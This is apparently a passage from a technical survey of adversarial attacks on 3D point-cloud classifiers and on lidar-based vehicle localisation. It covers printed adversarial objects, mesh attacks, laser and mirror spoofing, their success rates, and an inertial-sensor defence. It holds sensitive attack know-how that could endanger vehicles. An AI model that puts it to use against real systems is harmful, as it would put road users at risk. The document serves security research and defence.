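An attack's changes to a point cloud can be lost when someone builds and scans the object. If an attack slides points 0.02 along a tabletop, they still lie on the same flat board, and anyone who builds it gets an ordinary table. If the attack lifts one point 0.3 above the board, the attacker has to build a thin spike or leave the point out. If the spike's tip makes up a ten-thousandth of the object's surface, a random sample of 1,024 points still misses it about 90% of the time.

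Lidar measurements of an object also vary. The sensor records only the near side of the object, every distance it measures has some error, and an object twice as far away returns about a quarter as many points.

Making an attack harder to notice can make it less effective on physical objects. The shape-invariant attack hides its changes by moving points along the surface, but sampling the surface again erases this kind of movement. When Wen and colleagues adapted GeoA3 for physical objects, they kept only the part of each movement perpendicular to the surface, so that the attack would deform the object and not just rearrange its points.

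### Printing an adversarial object

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, attacked PointNet++ with objects that they 3D printed and scanned. Their attack combines a margin loss, which asks for a lead of 15 logits, with the Chamfer distance and a nearest-neighbour constraint:

$$D_K(S')=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,d_i,\qquad d_i=\frac1k\sum_{q\in N_k(i)}\lVert s'_i-q\rVert^2$$

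Here $N_k(i)$ contains the k nearest neighbours of point i. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if $d_i$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to points that are unusually far from their neighbours. If a point on a flat tabletop has all its neighbours 0.05 away, lifting it by 0.3 raises $d_i$ from 0.0025 to 0.0925. Like GeoA3's curvature term, the constraint favours smooth bulges over spikes, which are hard to turn into a surface.

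The attack also uses a different random subset of points at every step, so its success can't depend on one particular sample. It stops points from moving into the object, where a scanner couldn't see them. A standard algorithm, Poisson reconstruction, then fits a closed surface to the resulting points.

Before printing anything, Tsai and colleagues sampled new points from these surfaces by computer, taking either the surface points closest to the attack's points or random surface points. The table shows success rates averaged over six object classes, for a network that takes 1,024 points.

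| Attacker's goal | Before conversion to a surface | Surface, closest points | Surface, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| The second most likely label | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| A random label | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

The last column is the realistic one, because where a scanner samples an object doesn't depend on where the attack put its points. Tsai and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones using the success rates for the closest points, which range from 60.8% to 95.3%. With random points, a network that takes 2,048 points was even harder to fool. The attack produced a wrong label 30.8% of the time and a randomly chosen target label 1.9% of the time.

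Tsai and colleagues then printed and scanned ten objects, and seven still fooled the network. Most of the failures were complex objects, for which the scanner lost many points. Bowls and cups were also difficult because the scanner couldn't fully capture their inner surfaces. Tsai and colleagues don't explain how they chose the ten objects. With a sample this small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

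### Attacking the surface directly

Much of the loss happens when an algorithm turns altered points into a surface. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, avoid that step by altering the surface itself. They start from a mesh, which describes a surface as triangles joined at their corners, and sample points from it. A point on a triangle with corners $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ has the position

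$$p=\lambda_1v_1+\lambda_2v_2+\lambda_3v_3,\qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=1$$

If the first corner's weight $\lambda_1$ is 0.5, moving that corner by 0.1 moves the point by 0.05. The corner receives the point's gradient multiplied by the same weight, so the attack can minimise cross-entropy for the target label by moving the corners. Three penalties limit the distance from the original shape, keep each corner close to the average of its neighbours and discourage sharp folds.

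The next table compares this Mesh Attack with the nearest-neighbour attack and GeoA3. Each attack targets a random label, and the classifier receives points sampled from the final surface.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour attack | 14.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| GeoA3 | 19.7% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Mesh Attack | 90.2% | 98.0% | 59.4% |

GeoA3 reached its target label every time on PointNet before its points were turned into a surface. The set-ups differed somewhat, but that doesn't easily explain such a large difference between the attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took the first two rows from Wen and colleagues' paper and ran their own attack on a version of ModelNet40 in which every surface is closed. Many of the original models have gaps in their surfaces, which cut Mesh Attack's success from 85.4% to 57.2% in a separate test on PointNet.

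Mesh Attack also needs fairly large deformations. In the same tests, it succeeded 85.4% of the time when each corner could move by up to 0.1, 54.4% with a limit of 0.06 and only 5.5% with a limit of 0.02. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare the smallest changes to ordinary wear, so an object that merely looks worn would rarely have fooled the network.

Of 15 objects that were printed and scanned, 12 fooled PointNet. All 15 had already worked in simulation. If 90.2% of attacks work in simulation and 80% of those survive printing and scanning, the overall success rate would be about 72%, with a wide margin of error.

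### Making only real deformation count

An attack on an object's surface can still depend on the object's exact position. Tilting an object can be enough to change the label a classifier gives it, so a search for an attack may succeed partly by turning or resizing the object slightly. That effect disappears when a sensor views the object from another angle.

The usual remedy is to apply random rotations and other transformations during the search and minimise the average loss. But an attack that works well at nine angles out of ten can have a low average loss and still fail at the tenth. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore look for the transformations that harm the attack most:

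$$\min_{S'}\;\max_{T}\;f\big(T(S')\big)$$

The inner search finds a transformation T that raises the adversarial loss f, and the outer search changes the object until the attack works despite T. In practice, the method collects several such transformations at each stage, because an attack adjusted for only one could still fail under others.

HiT-ADV, the attack from *Hide in Thicket*, borrows this idea. It first scores each point by its influence on the classifier and by how much the curvature varies around it. Points with high scores become the centres of the deformation, because people are supposedly less likely to notice changes where the surface is already complex. The attack chooses a movement $\delta_i$ for each centre and moves every other point by a weighted average:

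$$p'=p+\frac{\sum_i g_i(p)\,\delta_i}{\sum_i g_i(p)}$$

The weight $g_i(p)$ falls smoothly with distance from centre i. Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together, which prevents outliers. But the formula divides by the sum of the weights, so a point far from every centre can still move. With a single centre, the entire object would shift by the same amount. The changes therefore extend beyond the complex regions, which may be why Chen and colleagues could see the deformations.

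In each round of the search for a physical attack, HiT-ADV resamples the cloud, which removes any advantage from sliding points along the surface. It also applies the rotation, shift and change of size that weaken the attack most. Any remaining success should come from the object's shape.

In digital tests, HiT-ADV produced a wrong label every time on PointNet and DGCNN. When PointNet was defended, the attack still succeeded 87.9% of the time after outlier removal and 72.3% after DUP-Net, compared with 18.8% and 13.7% for GeoA3. Adversarial training left HiT-ADV's success rate at 99.8%.

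In the same tests, Mesh Attack succeeded only 18.0% of the time after outlier removal. But in experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, PointNet correctly labelled only 5.7% of Mesh Attack's clouds after the same kind of defence. The tests in *Hide in Thicket* appear to have started from point clouds, without the original meshes, which would remove Mesh Attack's main advantage.

There is much less physical evidence for HiT-ADV. *Hide in Thicket* shows that the attack can work, with pictures of printed objects that fooled the classifier after scanning, but it doesn't report a success rate or the number of failed attempts.

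### Interfering with a vehicle's lidar

Besides fooling a classifier with a printed object, an attacker can disturb a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Like the attacks on ICP, this attack targets the matching of one scan with another, which uses neither labels nor label confidence.

Suppose a robot moves 0.4 m between scans, and 80 of 100 matched points correctly show that movement. If the other 20 are false and show no movement, the least-squares estimate is 0.32 m. The 0.08 m error grows to 0.8 m if this happens in ten successive scans. Real systems discard matches that look implausible, so false points do most harm when they resemble ordinary surfaces.

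Researchers have tested several such attacks on real sensors. *SLAMSpoof* uses laser light to erase real points or create false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to places that had been difficult to attack. Lao and colleagues hid parts of the surroundings behind material that absorbs the lidar's light, and *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) uses a mirror beside the route. The table gives the results of the physical tests.

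| Attack | Conditions | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| *SLAMSpoof*, erased points | Ground vehicle outdoors, three localisation methods | 4.2 to 8.4 m |
| *SLAMSpoof*, false points | The same | 2.8 to 4.8 m |
| Lao and colleagues | Selected pair of scans on a road, GeoTransformer | 5.95 m, up from 0.13 m |
| *D-SLAMSpoof* | Indoors, three localisation methods | Above 3 m in nearly all runs |
| *MirrorDrift* | Electric wheelchair outdoors, three localisation methods | 3.5 to 6.0 m |

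According to figures cited in *SLAMSpoof*, an error of 0.29 m can take a car to the lane line on a local road, and an error of 0.74 m can do so on a motorway. All the errors in the table are much larger. The paper's abstract reports errors above 4.2 m for all three methods, but this holds only when the attack erased points.

The attack's effect depended heavily on location. In a long, smooth corridor with the end wall hidden, a robot can still use the side walls to fix its position from left to right, but it can't tell how far it has travelled. In a street lined with varied buildings, many other surfaces could replace a hidden one. In *SLAMSpoof*'s simulations, average errors stayed below 0.7 m in the least vulnerable places and ranged from 1.3 to 16.7 m in the most vulnerable. The physical test also limited the lidar's range to 50 m, which left fewer surfaces for the vehicle to use.

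*D-SLAMSpoof* gives reason to doubt that detailed surroundings protect against these attacks. In simulations with recordings from a university campus, false points caused an error of at least 3 m in 22.8% of runs when they stayed in place and in 87.2% when they moved from scan to scan. The indoor result of nearly 100% comes from running each localisation method 100 times on the recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate physical attacks.

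Two of the three methods in that test combine lidar with an inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. *SLAMSpoof* had suggested this combination as a defence, but it didn't prevent the errors. Nagata and colleagues had more success using the inertial sensor as a separate check. Their defence compares the two sensors' estimates and ignores the lidar when they disagree. In simulation, it detected 97% of the errors caused by the attack, and 96% of its alarms were correct. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence.

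Some newer lidars can recognise their own laser pulses and reject others, which blocks many attacks that use external light. A mirror gets around this protection because it returns the lidar's own light. The sensor calculates positions as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so objects reflected in the mirror appear to be behind it. In simulation, reflections alone caused errors of 2.2 to 3.3 m, while blocking the view without a reflection caused errors of only 0.13 to 0.24 m.

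Nagata and colleagues tested the mirror outdoors against a lidar with this protection. They report only one error for each localisation method, so it's unclear how much the results would vary. In simulation, the effect weakened quickly as the mirror moved away from the route. Wind also made the attack hard to sustain.

Lao and colleagues' largest error, 5.95 m, occurred at a place they chose because it was vulnerable. After the attack, GeoTransformer estimated that the vehicle had barely moved between the two scans, so the error is probably close to the distance it had actually driven. A simulated version of the attack had a milder effect across the KITTI recordings. The share of scan pairs that GeoTransformer aligned to within 0.3 m and 0.5° fell from 94.4% to 78.9%.

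The test closest to a complete driving system was also a simulation. Lao and colleagues removed six regions from the lidar data in Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles. This caused errors of 0.28 m and 0.5 m at two positions. GPS gradually corrected the route once the vehicle had left the area. In the physical tests, neither GPS nor wheel sensors could correct the estimate.

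### What ModelNet40 can tell us about deployed systems

High success rates on ModelNet40 are poor predictors of how often a deployed system would fail. The benchmark's objects are complete and isolated, and most attacks on them assume access to the classifier's gradients. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* describes such white-box attacks as having limited use in the real world. Its black-box attack does not need the gradients, but it still adds points to a file rather than changing a physical object.

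Scans of real objects are more realistic data, but an attack on them isn't physical if the points are altered after the scan, as Nampoothiry and colleagues did when they fooled classifiers on ScanObjectNN. Even the printed objects were tested in easier conditions than they would face on a road. A desktop scanner can record an object from many sides at close range, while a passing car may get only a few dozen points from one side. The car would also scan the object many times and might compare the scans with camera images.

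Low average success is less reassuring when an attacker can try many shapes in private and needs only one that works. Zhang, Chen and colleagues printed only objects that had worked in simulation, so their success rate of 12 out of 15 is a poor estimate of the average, but a real attacker would select objects in the same way. An attacker may not need to disguise a whole object either, since LiDAttack fooled detectors in simulation by adding a few points beside a car.

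The lidar experiments are stronger evidence of a practical risk than anything on ModelNet40, because the interference passed through a real sensor and caused errors of several metres. They don't confirm the ModelNet40 results, though, because they exploit a weakness in how a vehicle works out its position by matching scans, not in a classifier. A classifier that resisted every attack on ModelNet40 would not prevent these errors.

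Results on ModelNet40 are most informative about systems that accept point clouds as files, such as a service that sorts uploaded 3D scans. An attacker can submit altered coordinates directly to such a system, so the attack doesn't have to still work after printing or a new scan. The main obstacles are an unfamiliar network and any cleaning the service applies to the points.
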